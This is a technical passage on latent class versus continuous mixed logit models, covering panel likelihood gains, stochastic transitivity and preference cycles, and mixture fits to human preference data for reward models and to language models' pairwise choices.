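The loss of 96 points is more than the 62 that separate the two mixtures in the New Zealand road survey, so a reported gap the size of the survey's may come from the search and not from the models. Stopping the search early can't make a model look better than it is, but it can make one look worse, and this may have happened to whichever model loses, latent class or continuous. The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starting points and keep the best result. If several starting points lead to the same highest value, the researcher can be more confident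 in it, though not certain.

The problem tends to get worse as the number of classes grows, because there are more ways to split and join groups. This also makes comparisons of log-likelihoods between, for example, three and four classes unreliable. If a larger model fits worse than a smaller one, it has not reached its best fit, because giving two of its classes the same weights would reproduce the smaller model.

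### Human preferences used to train language models

Developers train language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better. They usually fit a reward model, which is a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes each answer's score. This assumes that everyone shares the same scores. Two recent studies relax this assumption, one with classes and one with a continuous distribution.

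Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, use classes. Each class has its own reward function, and a second network predicts the class shares from the prompt, so a medical question and a request for a poem can have different mixtures. They trained the system on comparisons that weren't labelled by group. In a second stage, they adjusted the shares using a small number of comparisons with more context, such as a user's instructions. They report that the separate reward functions did better than the baselines on benchmarks that score answers on several dimensions. With the second stage, the system matched methods that use more detailed labels or adapt to each user at test time. Their comparison includes other mixtures and ensembles, but no continuous mixed logit.

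Two of the three training sets that Shen, Yao and colleagues used also had discrete differences built in. Raters had scored the answers on several dimensions. The researchers turned each dimension into its own set of comparisons, removed the pairs on which all the dimensions agreed, and mixed the rest. Classes found in such data may correspond to these dimensions, so they aren't evidence that people fall into groups.

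They also prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable error when the population consists of groups with different preferences. Suppose half of the raters prefer answer X with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.1. A single model predicts 0.5, with an average loss of 0.69 per comparison (the negative log of the probability given to the actual choice). If each rater's group were known, the loss would be 0.33. But a mixture with no information about the rater's group also predicts 0.5 for this pair and has the same loss as the single model. To do better, it needs evidence of the group, such as the rater's earlier choices or something in the prompt.

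Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, use a continuous distribution, but only for how strongly people express their preferences. Their starting point is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model directly on comparisons. It sets the probability of preferring one answer to $\sigma(b\,\Delta r)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in the answers' implied rewards and $b$ is a fixed strength. MixDPO replaces this with an average over strengths:

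$$P = \int \sigma(b\,\Delta r)\, p(b)\, db$$

where $p(b)$ is a log-normal or gamma distribution, so that $b$ is always positive. Imai and colleagues tested the method with two small open-weight language models on three sets of human preferences. It improved their aggregate measure of performance by up to 11.2 points over standard DPO, and the gains were largest where the estimated strength varied most. On data with more uniform preferences, the distribution shrank towards a single strength. They compared it with fixed strengths and not with latent classes.

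Since $b$ is never negative, everyone prefers the same answer and differs only in how reliably they choose it. The model also draws a new strength for every comparison and averages over it, which amounts to replacing the logistic curve with another curve. For example, if half of the comparisons have a strength of 0.5 and half have a strength of 3, the better answer wins 79% of the time when $\Delta r = 1$ and 91% when $\Delta r = 3$. A fixed strength that gives 79% when $\Delta r = 1$ gives 98% when $\Delta r = 3$. The new curve therefore gives the worse answer a higher chance of being chosen when the difference is large, which could help training even if all the raters were alike and some labels were mistakes.

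Comparing MiCRo with MixDPO doesn't test discrete against continuous weights, because MiCRo lets the ranking of the answers differ between classes, while MixDPO keeps one ranking and varies the strength of preference. A direct test would need to fit both forms to the same data, let the same weights vary in each, and keep each rater's comparisons together. PRISM, one of the data sets Imai and colleagues used, has over 1,500 annotators with demographic information and could be a starting point.

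## What does the gain in fit from a mixture measure?

When each person makes several choices, most of the gain in fit measures how much a person's choices resemble one another. Little or none of it comes from better predictions of a single choice when the person's other choices are unknown. Hess and van Cranenburgh separated these two parts in data on everyday trips and from a vaccine survey, and the resemblance accounted for over 90% of the gain in all fourteen mixtures they fitted.

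In the earlier example, half of the people pick the first option 90% of the time and the other half pick it 10% of the time. A mixture that describes both types exactly predicts a new person's first choice no better than a coin flip, but it gives two identical choices by one person a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.5. If 1,000 people choose twice each, the mixture's log-likelihood is on average about 222 points higher than the coin's, and with ten choices each it is about 3,000 points higher.

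### Forecasts with and without a history

An unconditional forecast uses only the estimated mixing distribution, while a conditional forecast also uses the person's earlier choices. In the example, someone who has picked the first option once belongs to the 0.9 type with probability 0.9, so the conditional forecast that they will pick it again is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. After two such picks, the forecast is 0.89.

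The panel likelihood is a product of conditional forecasts. The probability that a person picks the first option three times is $(0.9^3 + 0.1^3)/2 = 0.365$, which equals $0.5 \times 0.82 \times 0.89$. To see why this holds in general, let $A_t$ be the panel likelihood of a person's first $t$ choices, with $A_0 = 1$. By Bayes' rule, the conditional forecast gives choice $t$ a probability of $A_t / A_{t-1}$, and in the product of these ratios everything cancels except the last term:

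$$\frac{A_1}{A_0} \times \frac{A_2}{A_1} \times \dots \times \frac{A_T}{A_{T-1}} = A_T$$

Any order of the choices gives the same $A_T$. The cross-sectional likelihood is the corresponding product of unconditional forecasts. So a researcher who maximises the panel likelihood gets the model that best forecasts each choice from the person's other choices. The researcher then typically uses that model to forecast the choices of people with no recorded history.

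### Splitting the gain

Hess and van Cranenburgh compare each mixture with a model that has the same attributes and fixed weights. Let $LL^{P}$ and $LL^{CS}$ be the mixture's panel and cross-sectional log-likelihoods, both computed at the estimates that maximise the panel likelihood, and let $LL^{0}$ be the log-likelihood of the fixed-weight model. Adding and subtracting $LL^{CS}$ gives

$$\underbrace{LL^{P} - LL^{0}}_{\text{gain in fit}} = \underbrace{LL^{P} - LL^{CS}}_{\text{choice consistency}} + \underbrace{LL^{CS} - LL^{0}}_{\text{realised heterogeneity}}$$

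Choice consistency is the sum, over all of a person's choices after the first, of the logarithm of the conditional forecast divided by the unconditional one. In the example, a person who makes the same choice twice contributes $\ln(0.82/0.5) = 0.49$, and one who switches contributes $\ln(0.18/0.5) = -1.02$. The average per person is 0.222, so choice consistency accounts for the whole gain of 222 points for 1,000 people.

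The gap between fit and prediction appears even in the example, where the mixture is exactly right, so it can't be due only to overfitting, as some researchers have suggested. A more flexible mixing distribution doesn't close the gap, because an unconditional forecast can't use choice consistency under any distribution.

Realised heterogeneity is the part of the gain that unconditional forecasts can use, and it can be negative. To find out why, Hess and van Cranenburgh estimated every mixture a second time by maximising the cross-sectional likelihood. They call the resulting improvement over the fixed-weight model, which has no mixing, the ceiling, because it is the most the mixture can gain in fitting single choices. The panel estimates always fall short of the ceiling. When the shortfall is larger than the ceiling, realised heterogeneity is negative and the mixture fits single choices worse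 than the fixed-weight model.

### Trips and vaccines

The trip data come from a smartphone app that tracked 373 people as they travelled by car, bus, rail, taxi, bicycle or on foot. They made 11,022 trips, with a median of 27 per person. In the vaccine survey, 2,147 people in the UK answered six questions each. Every question offered two vaccines, both in a free and a paid version, and the option of no vaccine.

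Hess and van Cranenburgh split the people at random into five groups and fitted the models five times, leaving out a different group each time. For everyone else, they also left out the last four trips or the last vaccine question. All their results are averages over the five rounds.

They fitted seven mixtures to each data set. Two were continuous mixed logits, with normal distributions for some weights and skewed ones for others. Three had three latent classes. The last two used a flexible distribution over 5,000 fixed points, with polynomials to set the probability of each point. The variants of each type differ in whether and how they use sex, age and income. For the vaccines, all the models build on a nested logit, a version of the logit in which the vaccine options can share some of their noise. The table shows the variants without personal characteristics. (Because of rounding, some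 rows are off by one.)

| Data | Mixture | Gain in fit | Choice consistency | Realised heterogeneity | Ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | Continuous | 986 | 1,114 | −128 | 115 | 243 |
| Trips | Three classes | 684 | 717 | −32 | 257 | 290 |
| Trips | Flexible | 1,057 | 1,071 | −14 | 230 | 243 |
| Vaccines | Continuous | 1,475 | 1,375 | 100 | 167 | 67 |
| Vaccines | Three classes | 1,280 | 1,225 | 55 | 224 | 169 |
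| Vaccines | Flexible | 1,640 | 1,501 | 139 | 283 | 144 |

For the trips, realised heterogeneity is negative for all seven mixtures, though for the flexible mixture in the table it is too close to zero to be sure of the sign. For the vaccines, it is positive for all seven but is only 2% to 8% of the gain in fit.

Panel length probably explains much of this difference. When Hess and van Cranenburgh kept only the last few trips of each person, realised heterogeneity became positive. The sign changed between ten and fifteen trips per person for the continuous model, and somewhat later for latent classes. The resemblance per choice is modest in both data sets, about a tenth of the maximum possible for that number of options, but it adds up over a long sequence.

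Whether classes or continuous weights fit better depends on the likelihood. On the panel likelihood, the continuous model fits better than three classes by 301 points for the trips and 196 for the vaccines. When both are estimated to fit single choices, the three classes fit better by 142 and 57 points, which may be partly because they have more parameters (44 against 22 for the trips). But whether people fall into types can't depend on which likelihood is used, so neither ranking is strong evidence about whether types exist.

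The flexible distribution put most of its probability on a small number of its 5,000 points, even though its building blocks are smooth. It therefore resembled a list of classes, and almost all of its gain in fit still came from choice consistency.

### Predicting new choices

On the trip data, the continuous model gave an average probability of 0.739 to the options chosen by people left out of the estimation. The latent class model gave 0.766, and the plain logit gave 0.778, despite fitting 986 points worse than the continuous model.

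The average probability rewards overconfidence. If an option has a true probability of 0.7, a forecaster who always says 1 averages 0.7, while one who correctly says 0.7 averages only 0.58. The average log-probability doesn't have this problem, and on that measure the continuous model is only slightly worse than the logit (−0.450 against −0.440), while the flexible mixture is marginally better (−0.437). So the large gain in fit left predictions for the trips roughly unchanged, and I would not read the four-point gap in average probability as a sign of serious harm.

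For new people in the vaccine survey, the mixtures matched the nested logit on average probability and were slightly better on log-probability. In both data sets, and for all fourteen mixtures, the version estimated to fit single choices gave new people's choices a higher average probability than the panel version did.

The ranking reverses when the forecast can use a person's earlier choices. The table gives the average predicted probability of the chosen option in later choices by people in the estimation sample.

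| Model | Trips, history ignored | Trips, history used | Vaccines, history ignored | Vaccines, history used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 0.774 | 0.774 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| Three classes | 0.762 | 0.825 | 0.329 | 0.409 |
| Flexible | 0.757 | 0.855 | 0.335 | 0.463 |
| Continuous | 0.735 | 0.857 | 0.330 | 0.465 |

For a new traveller, one observed trip raises the continuous model's average probability by about 6 percentage points, and three raise it by about 9. The latent class model gains less from observed trips than the other mixtures do, probably because three classes can describe an individual in less detail than a continuous distribution can.

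Without a history, these results allow for a small forecasting benefit, which Hess and van Cranenburgh had ruled out in 2025 from the same two data sets. Mixing also helped a lot on the last vaccine question, which was the same for everyone and combined long waits for the free vaccines with high fees for the paid ones. The nested logit predicted that 83% would choose a free vaccine, the continuous mixture predicted 72%, and 72% did. A single question, always asked last, is weak evidence, but it suggests that a mixture may predict overall shares better when the options change.

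### How a wrong mixing distribution distorts the spread

The spread of the weights determines both how the shares respond to the attributes and how much each person's choices resemble one another. If people have stable weights from the assumed distribution, one spread fits both. Otherwise the panel estimate is a compromise, and the more choices each person makes, the closer it is to the spread that fits the resemblance.

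Habit can make a mixture fit better even when everyone has the same tastes. Suppose everyone is indifferent between two options, flips a coin the first time, and then repeats that choice with probability 0.82. With two choices per person, these data are fit perfectly by a mixture in which half the people choose the first option with probability 0.9 each time and the other half choose it with probability 0.1.

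In this example the false spread doesn't distort single-choice forecasts, but it can when preferences strongly favor one option. If the car is better than the bus by 2 units of utility for everyone, 88% drive. If the model gives that advantage a standard deviation of 2.7 and the other weights stay the same, the predicted share falls to 73%. The estimator can partly offset this by adjusting the other weights, but those weights also have to fit how each person responds to time and cost.

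On the trip data, the estimated standard deviation of the bus constant was 2.7 under panel estimation and 0.02 when estimated from single choices. For the cycling constant, the estimates were 4.5 and 2.6. Panel estimation can also distort the spread downward, and the weight on cost varied less under it. If people's weights change from one choice to the next, their choices resemble one another less than stable weights would imply, so the panel estimate of the spread is smaller.

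To check that this wasn't chance, Hess and van Cranenburgh treated one fitted continuous model as the truth and simulated twenty data sets from it. The shortfall in the simulated data averaged 34 points and never exceeded about 46, compared with 242 in the real data. So stable weights from the assumed distribution almost certainly did not produce the trips. It is less clear what did, but possible explanations are that people often go out and return by the same mode, and that the travel times of the options they didn't take may contain errors. Adding the previous choice to the model, on one of the five rounds, removed only about a fifth of the choice consistency and raised the shortfall to 440.

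Krueger, Bierlaire and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the predictive abilities of mixed logit models*, tested one remedy, which is to let weights vary within people as well as between them. It did not significantly improve predictions, even when tastes varied a lot within people and each person made many choices, and it took at least seven times as much computation. Hess and Train (2011), in *Recovery of inter- and intra-personal heterogeneity using mixed logit models*, warn that the correct pattern of variation can be hard to recover, especially when weights vary within a person.

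### Resemblance is not evidence of types

A large panel gain shows that the choices within a unit resemble one another, but types are only one possible reason. Suppose each person picks the first option with their own probability $p$, and $p$ averages 0.5 across the population. The probability that a person makes the same choice twice is then

$$0.5 + 2 \times \text{variance of } p$$

so with two choices per person, only the variance matters. Two types at 0.7 and 0.3 have a variance of 0.04 and repeat their choice with probability 0.58. A smooth, single-peaked spread of $p$ with a standard deviation of 0.2 has the same variance and gives the same 0.58. So does a population of indifferent people who repeat their first choice 58% of the time out of habit. For 1,000 people, the expected gain over a coin flip is about 13 points in all three cases.

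We can't distinguish these populations by the size of the gain alone, but we can with longer sequences. The same is true when the unit is a conversation with a language model. Answers within a conversation may resemble one another because the conversation fixed one of several sets of preference weights or a point on a continuous range of them, or because the model follows its own earlier answers.

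When a mixture draws new weights for every answer, as in the one Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models, choice consistency is zero by construction. The whole gain in fit must therefore come from predicting individual answers better. Habit within a unit can't produce this gain, but the gain also doesn't show whether any component lasts from one answer to the next.

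## Do intransitive choices show several fixed orderings?

Intransitive choices alone don't show that there are several fixed orderings. Someone who usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't be following one ranking, but the cycle could come either from several rankings taking turns or from a single connected cloud of weights. Intransitive choices do exclude some models, and which ones depends on the kind of transitivity that fails.

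### Four conditions

Let $P(x,y)$ be the probability of choosing $x$ when the only other option is $y$. The first three conditions in the table are the forms of stochastic transitivity, which apply when $P(x,y)$ and $P(y,z)$ are both at least 1/2. The triangle inequality applies to any three items. The third column gives the lowest value of $P(x,z)$ that each condition allows when $P(x,y)$ and $P(y,z)$ are 0.6 and 0.8.

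| Condition | Formula | Lowest $P(x,z)$ | A failure excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $P(x,z) \ge \max\{P(x,y), P(y,z)\}$ | 0.8 | One fixed utility with independent, identically distributed noise |
| Moderate | $P(x,z) \ge \min\{P(x,y), P(y,z)\}$ | 0.6 | Normally distributed weights, with normal noise or none |
| Weak | $P(x,z) \ge 1/2$ | 0.5 | Any symmetric cloud of weights with independent, identically distributed noise |
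| Triangle inequality | $P(x,z) \ge P(x,y) + P(y,z) - 1$ | 0.4 | Every random utility model |

Fishburn's *Binary choice probabilities* (1973) examines several versions of these conditions. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) uses a slightly stricter form of the moderate condition, in which $P(x,z)$ must exceed the smaller of the other two probabilities unless all three are equal. The paper notes that no finite data set can distinguish this form from the less strict one.

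The strong form of stochastic transitivity implies the moderate form, which implies both the weak form and the triangle inequality. Neither of those two implies the other. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 satisfy the weak form but violate the triangle inequality, which requires the third probability to be at least 0.8 when the first two are 0.9.

According to *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), the strong form restricts the choice probabilities enough that the estimation error shrinks as the number of items grows, while the two weaker forms are too loose for meaningful estimation.

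### Why each failure excludes what it does

**Strong form.** Suppose each item has a fixed utility $u$ plus independent noise drawn from the same distribution for every item. The difference between two noise terms then has the same distribution for every pair, so $P(x,y) = F(u(x) - u(y))$ for a single increasing function $F$. If $x$ is 0.3 better than $y$ and $y$ is 0.5 better than $z$, then $x$ is 0.8 better than $z$. That is the largest of the three gaps, so $x$ beats $z$ at least as often as $x$ beats $y$ or $y$ beats $z$. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) also explains the strong form by distances on a one-dimensional scale. The strong form holds whatever the shape of the noise, so a violation rules out every model of this kind, including the plain logit and Bradley–Terry models. It doesn't rule out mixtures, including continuous ones. The same limit applies to the test that Chawla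 and colleagues ran on language models, which the next section describes.

**Moderate form.** If the weights are normal with mean $m$ and there is no other noise, the utility gap between two items is normal too, and

$$P(x,y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m \cdot (x-y)}{s(x,y)}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $s(x,y)$ is the standard deviation of the gap. Standard deviations behave like distances, in that $s(x,z)$ is never more than $s(x,y) + s(y,z)$. The average gaps simply add up. So if both of the smaller steps have a ratio of at least $r$, the step from $x$ to $z$ does too, and the moderate form follows. He and Natenzon prove a converse. Any pairwise probabilities that satisfy their moderate form, on a finite set of items, are an increasing function of a utility difference divided by a distance.

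In a companion paper, *Random Choice and Differentiation*, He and Natenzon (2023) extend the normal case to other elliptical distributions, whose contours are ellipses like the normal's. They caution that adding independent errors to such a model causes predictable departures from their conditions. With logit noise, then, weak stochastic transitivity is guaranteed but moderate stochastic transitivity is not.

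The **weak form** of transitivity holds if the weights are spread symmetrically around $m$, so that deviations of $\delta$ and $-\delta$ are equally likely. The random part of each utility gap, including the noise, is then symmetric around zero, so $x$ is chosen over $y$ more than half the time exactly when $m \cdot x$ is larger than $m \cdot y$. The majority choices therefore follow the ranking by average weights and cannot form a cycle.

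This covers the usual mixed logit with a normal distribution. It also covers a latent class model with two equally large classes, which are symmetric around their midpoint. A cycle is therefore evidence against some discrete models as well as some continuous ones.

Voting theory has a similar symmetry. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, show that a policy is a majority equilibrium only if, for any range of directions, exactly as many voters want to move it in those directions as in the opposite ones.

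In a random utility model, every draw of utilities ranks the items. Item $x$ does not beat $y$ in a share $1 - P(x,y)$ of the draws, and $y$ does not beat $z$ in a share $1 - P(y,z)$. In all the remaining draws, $x$ beats $y$ and $y$ beats $z$, so $x$ beats $z$. The triangle inequality $P(x,z) \geq P(x,y) + P(y,z) - 1$ therefore holds however the utilities vary, provided that the draws for each pair come from the same distribution.

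For up to five items, the triangle inequalities are also sufficient, so if they all hold, some distribution over orderings gives exactly the observed probabilities (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011, *Transitivity of Preferences*). With six items they are no longer sufficient. In an example from He and Natenzon, the probabilities satisfy even the moderate form of stochastic transitivity, but no distribution over orderings can produce them.

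### One cloud that breaks the strong form

He and Natenzon retell the statistician Leonard Savage's example of a child who can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except that it has a bell. The child would always take the bicycle with the bell over the one without, but still hesitates between it and the pony. The strong form would require the child to always choose the bicycle with the bell over the pony.

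The same is true of a continuous distribution of weights. Suppose two attributes have independent normal weights, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.3, and the noise is negligible. The items are A = (3, 0), A′ = (2.9, 0) and B = (0, 2.85).

- A beats A′ whenever the first weight is positive, which has probability 0.9996.
- A′ beats B with probability 0.516. The utility gap averages only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.22.
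- A beats B with probability 0.548, because the gap averages 0.15 with a standard deviation of 1.24.

The strong form would require the last probability to be at least 0.9996. The moderate form requires only 0.516, so it holds. A mixture of two fixed orderings can also violate the strong form. If half of the choices follow the ranking A, A′, B and half follow B, A, A′, then A always beats A′, but choices in the other two pairs split evenly.

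The failure depends on tastes varying a lot relative to the noise. If we add standard logit noise without changing the weights, the three probabilities become about 0.525, 0.510 and 0.529, and the strong form holds. If we also multiply all the weights by a large number such as 100, it fails again.

He and Natenzon collect three experiments with the same pattern. The last column gives the probability that the strong form requires.

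| Experiment | First over second | Second over third | First over third | Strong form requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prison inmates choosing the larger of two rectangles | 85% | 50% | 67% | 85% |
| Students choosing between lotteries | 95% | 50% | 78% | 95% |
| Female túngara frogs choosing between mating calls | 63% | 84% | 69% | 84% |

In the rectangle experiment, the second and third rectangles had equal areas, and the first was slightly larger. People noticed the difference more often when the two shapes being compared were similar. Differences in how hard the pairs are to compare explain this more naturally than several rankings of rectangles by size would.

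### Cycles from three orderings

The standard example of a cycle comes from the Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 work on voting. Suppose a third of the voters rank three candidates A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so the majority preference is a cycle even though each voter's ranking is transitive.

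Regenwetter and colleagues give a version with a single person. A student repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place, so each building gives one of Condorcet's three rankings. Her choices violate the weak form of stochastic transitivity but satisfy the triangle inequality, which holds with equality.

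In this case the orderings can be read off the choices. The three rankings that Condorcet used agree with two steps of the cycle each, and the other three possible rankings agree with one. So if $c$ is the share of draws that give one of Condorcet's rankings,

$$P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) = 2c + (1 - c) = 1 + c$$

When each step has probability 2/3, the sum is 2 and $c$ is 1. A random utility model can produce this cycle only if its draws rank the items in exactly these three ways, each a third of the time. The weights still need not fall into three classes, because the strength of the preferences could vary continuously within each ranking.

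### A cycle from one cloud

Weaker cycles do not even require the weights to favor a few rankings. Suppose the two weights are spread evenly over an equilateral triangle with corners at

$$(0,\,1), \qquad \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right), \qquad \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2},\,-\tfrac12\right)$$

so that both weights average zero. The items sit at the corners of another triangle:

$$A = \left(\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad B = \left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad C = (-1,\,0)$$

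A and B differ only in the second attribute, and B has more of it, so A beats B whenever the second weight is negative. The second weight is positive in a smaller triangle inside the weight triangle, two thirds as tall and so with 4/9 of the area. A therefore beats B with probability 5/9. The other two comparisons are the same after rotating the weight triangle by a third of a turn, so B beats C and C beats A with probability 5/9 as well.

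The three corners of the weight triangle give Condorcet's rankings, but the cloud also contains the other three rankings. The table compares the cloud with Condorcet's cycle and with a third source of choices, in which two thirds of the answers are coin flips and the rest follow Condorcet's rankings.

| Source of the choices | Each step of the cycle | Each of Condorcet's rankings | Each of the other rankings |
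|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed orderings | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Even spread over a triangle | 5/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Three fixed orderings, with coin flips two thirds of the time | 5/9 | (1/9, plus coin flips) | (coin flips only) |

The last two rows give the same probabilities for all three pairs. If each answer is a fresh draw, we cannot distinguish a continuous distribution of preferences from three noisy orderings, however many answers we collect about these pairs.

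The cycle remains under logit noise, but it becomes weaker. If the largest utility gap between two items anywhere in the cloud is 4 units, each step has a probability of about 51.5%, and it takes about 4,600 answers per pair to put that two standard errors above one half.

Noise can create a cycle when there is only one attribute. Suppose 80% of draws give the attribute a weight of −0.5 and 20% give it a weight of 3, and three items have 0, 0.5 and 1 units of it. With logit noise, the second item beats the first 51.4% of the time and the third beats the second 51.4% of the time, but the first beats the third 50.7% of the time. The draws contain only two orderings, and without the noise the majority would follow the more common one. When two items are close, the majority choice depends on the average weight, which is positive, but as they get further apart it depends more on how many of the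 weights are positive. A continuous distribution with a positive mean and mostly negative values can produce a cycle in the same way.

### Strong cycles exclude more

The average weights can't give every step of a cycle a positive utility gap, because the gaps add up to zero. If there are two weights, spread evenly over a convex region, any line through the point of average weights leaves at least 4/9 of the area on each side. So when noise is negligible, at least one step of any cycle has a probability of 5/9 or less. With more weights the limit rises, but it stays below 64%.

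Caplin and Nalebuff (1988) find the same number in *On 64%-Majority Rule*. They show that requiring a 64% majority eliminates all cycles if voters' attitudes are similar enough, a condition that restricts both individual preferences and their distribution.

A cycle in which every step has a probability of about 2/3 therefore rules out a single even cloud of this kind. It doesn't rule out a continuous distribution with three separate humps, or one with three long arms that meet at zero. The weights in the three-armed distribution don't form separate groups, but each arm corresponds to one of Condorcet's rankings.

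### Cycles in human choices

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky asked eight students to choose between five gambles. Each student saw each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other questions in between. Tversky found majority cycles and concluded that individuals can have intransitive preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues object that a majority cycle doesn't show that a person's preferences are intransitive, as the earlier example of the adviser illustrates. They add that in a 1985 reanalysis with the correct statistical test, only one of Tversky's violations of the weak form was significant.

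They tested the triangle inequalities instead. Of 107 data sets that pool choices across people, 12 violated the inequalities, four of them significantly at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. They conclude that the data from many studies designed to elicit intransitive choices are consistent with transitive preferences. Their model allows any distribution over orderings, so a good fit doesn't show that there are only a few orderings or that the underlying weights are discrete.

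Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, warns that tests of the weak form and the triangle inequality can both mislead when preferences are mixed and people make errors. Suppose everyone prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, but makes mistakes in 5% of the choices between neighbors and 30% of the choices between $x$ and $z$, perhaps because that pair is confusing. People then choose $x$ over $y$ with probability 0.95, $y$ over $z$ with probability 0.95, and $x$ over $z$ with probability 0.70, which breaks the triangle inequality even though everyone has the same ordering. Random utility models can't represent these errors, because the errors depend on the pair and not on the individual items.

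Tsai and Böckenholt (2006), in *Modelling intransitive preferences*, relax a different assumption by letting an item's utility change from one comparison to the next, so that its values are related but not identical. They applied the model to a replication of Tversky's gambles and report that it can account for systematic violations of transitivity.

### Does the ordering last?

Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person draws an ordering anew for each choice. In a reply, Birnbaum contrasts this with a model in which a person keeps the same true preferences throughout a block of questions and makes random errors.

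We can tell whether a unit draws a new ranking for each answer or keeps the same one by asking it about all three pairs. Suppose Condorcet's three rankings are equally likely. If the unit draws a new ranking for each answer, its three answers form a cycle in one direction with probability $(2/3)^3 = 8/27$ and in the other with probability $(1/3)^3 = 1/27$, for a total of 1/3. If it keeps one ranking and makes no errors, its answers never form a cycle.

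The same test works for the triangular cloud. Intransitive answers total about 26% if each unit gets a new draw for every question, and zero if it keeps one draw throughout. If units keep their draws, each unit's three answers also reveal its ranking. Condorcet's orderings then produce only three rankings, while the cloud produces all six. However, a latent class model with six classes could match the cloud's shares exactly.

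## What have mixture fits to language models' choices found?

On some tasks, a mixture of several rankings predicts a language model's choices better than a single ranking. Chawla and colleagues fitted such mixtures to seven models and found between one and nearly five classes, depending on the model and the task. But they didn't compare the classes with a continuous distribution of weights, and some of the classes may exist only because the study pooled answers to different versions of each question. Other researchers have fitted a single utility function to each language model. These functions predict the models' majority choices well, but their weights change a lot when the prompt changes.

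### Fifty items and eight versions of each question

Two of the four tasks have right answers. In one, the models choose which of two US cities has more people, and in the other, which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life. In the remaining two tasks, they choose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit, in dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment. Each task has 50 items, which make 1,225 pairs. The seven models have between 7 and 35 billion parameters and are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

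Some of the four wordings gave the model a role, such as a professional comedian. Each wording was used with both orders of the items, for eight versions of each question, and each model answered every version several times. The items had random letters as labels, and the model had to name one of them.

### A test for a single ordering

Before fitting any classes, Chawla and colleagues tested whether one ordering plus noise could explain the choices. They ranked the items by average win rate against all the others. For each of the 19,600 groups of three items, they measured how far the first item's win rate over the third fell short of what strong stochastic transitivity (the strictest condition in the previous section) requires, then averaged these shortfalls.

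Sampling error alone causes some shortfall. To measure how much, they fitted a rising curve that predicts the probability of choosing one item over another from the gap between their average win rates, then simulated 1,000 data sets from it. The real shortfall was larger than in the simulations for nearly every combination of model and task, and it stayed larger within each of the eight versions of the question. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would rather sacrifice a male athlete than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly prefers sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

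The curve is approximate because average win rates can substitute for scores only if the scores are fairly close together. They probably aren't for cities and isotopes, where many pairs should be easy.

Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models obey strong transitivity, which is true only in their narrow sense of the term. The test therefore rejects the single Bradley–Terry model but not a continuous mixture.

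The letters may also have caused some of the intransitive choices. The published algorithm picks two letters for each pair of items and keeps them for all eight versions of the question. Language models often favor particular letters. In *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026), which tests whether models can randomize, Qwen3.8 27B chose an option 29 percentage points less often when its label was J than when it was F. Suppose a model is indifferent between three items but picks its favorite letter 60% of the time. Either item in a pair is then equally likely to be the majority choice, and the majority choices form a cycle a quarter of the time. Chawla and colleagues mention that one could repeat the test with the letters held fixed, but they checked only wording and order.

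### Between one class and five

The mixture has up to five classes, each with its own score for every item and its own share of answers that are effectively coin flips. This gives it 254 free parameters, compared with 49 for a single Bradley–Terry model. A prior distribution on the class shares penalizes unnecessary classes.

Chawla and colleagues report an effective number of classes, which is 1 if one class has all the weight and 5 if five classes have equal weight. The formula is

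$$k_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_k \pi_k \ln \pi_k\right)$$

The table gives this number for each model and task. The figure in brackets is the average shortfall in strong transitivity beyond what a single ordering would produce, in percentage points, and is the median over the eight versions of the question. An asterisk marks fits where the estimation algorithm didn't converge properly.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
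|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 (7.8) | 4.08 (2.1) | 1.64* (2.4) | 2.99 (1.7) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 (2.6) | 1.99 (1.9) | 2.00 (1.2) | 2.18 (1.7) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 (8.6) | 1.00 (4.1) | 1.00 (2.8) | 1.00 (2.4) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 (3.3) | 1.00 (3.1) | 3.12 (1.1) | 1.00 (1.1) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 (9.2) | 1.00 (7.7) | 3.49* (5.8) | 4.86 (6.3) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* (3.9) | 4.48 (5.5) | 1.88 (3.8) | 3.03 (3.0) |
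| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 (8.6) | 2.97* (not given) | 1.00 (1.7) | 1.11 (0.0) |

Models with larger shortfalls tend to need more classes, as one would expect if several orderings caused the intransitive choices, but the relationship is weak. The eight fits with exactly one class have an average shortfall of 3.3 points, and those with 1.6 or more classes average 4.3 points. On half-lives, OLMo 3 7B has the largest shortfall and one class, while DeepSeek-R1 14B has a much smaller shortfall and about four classes.

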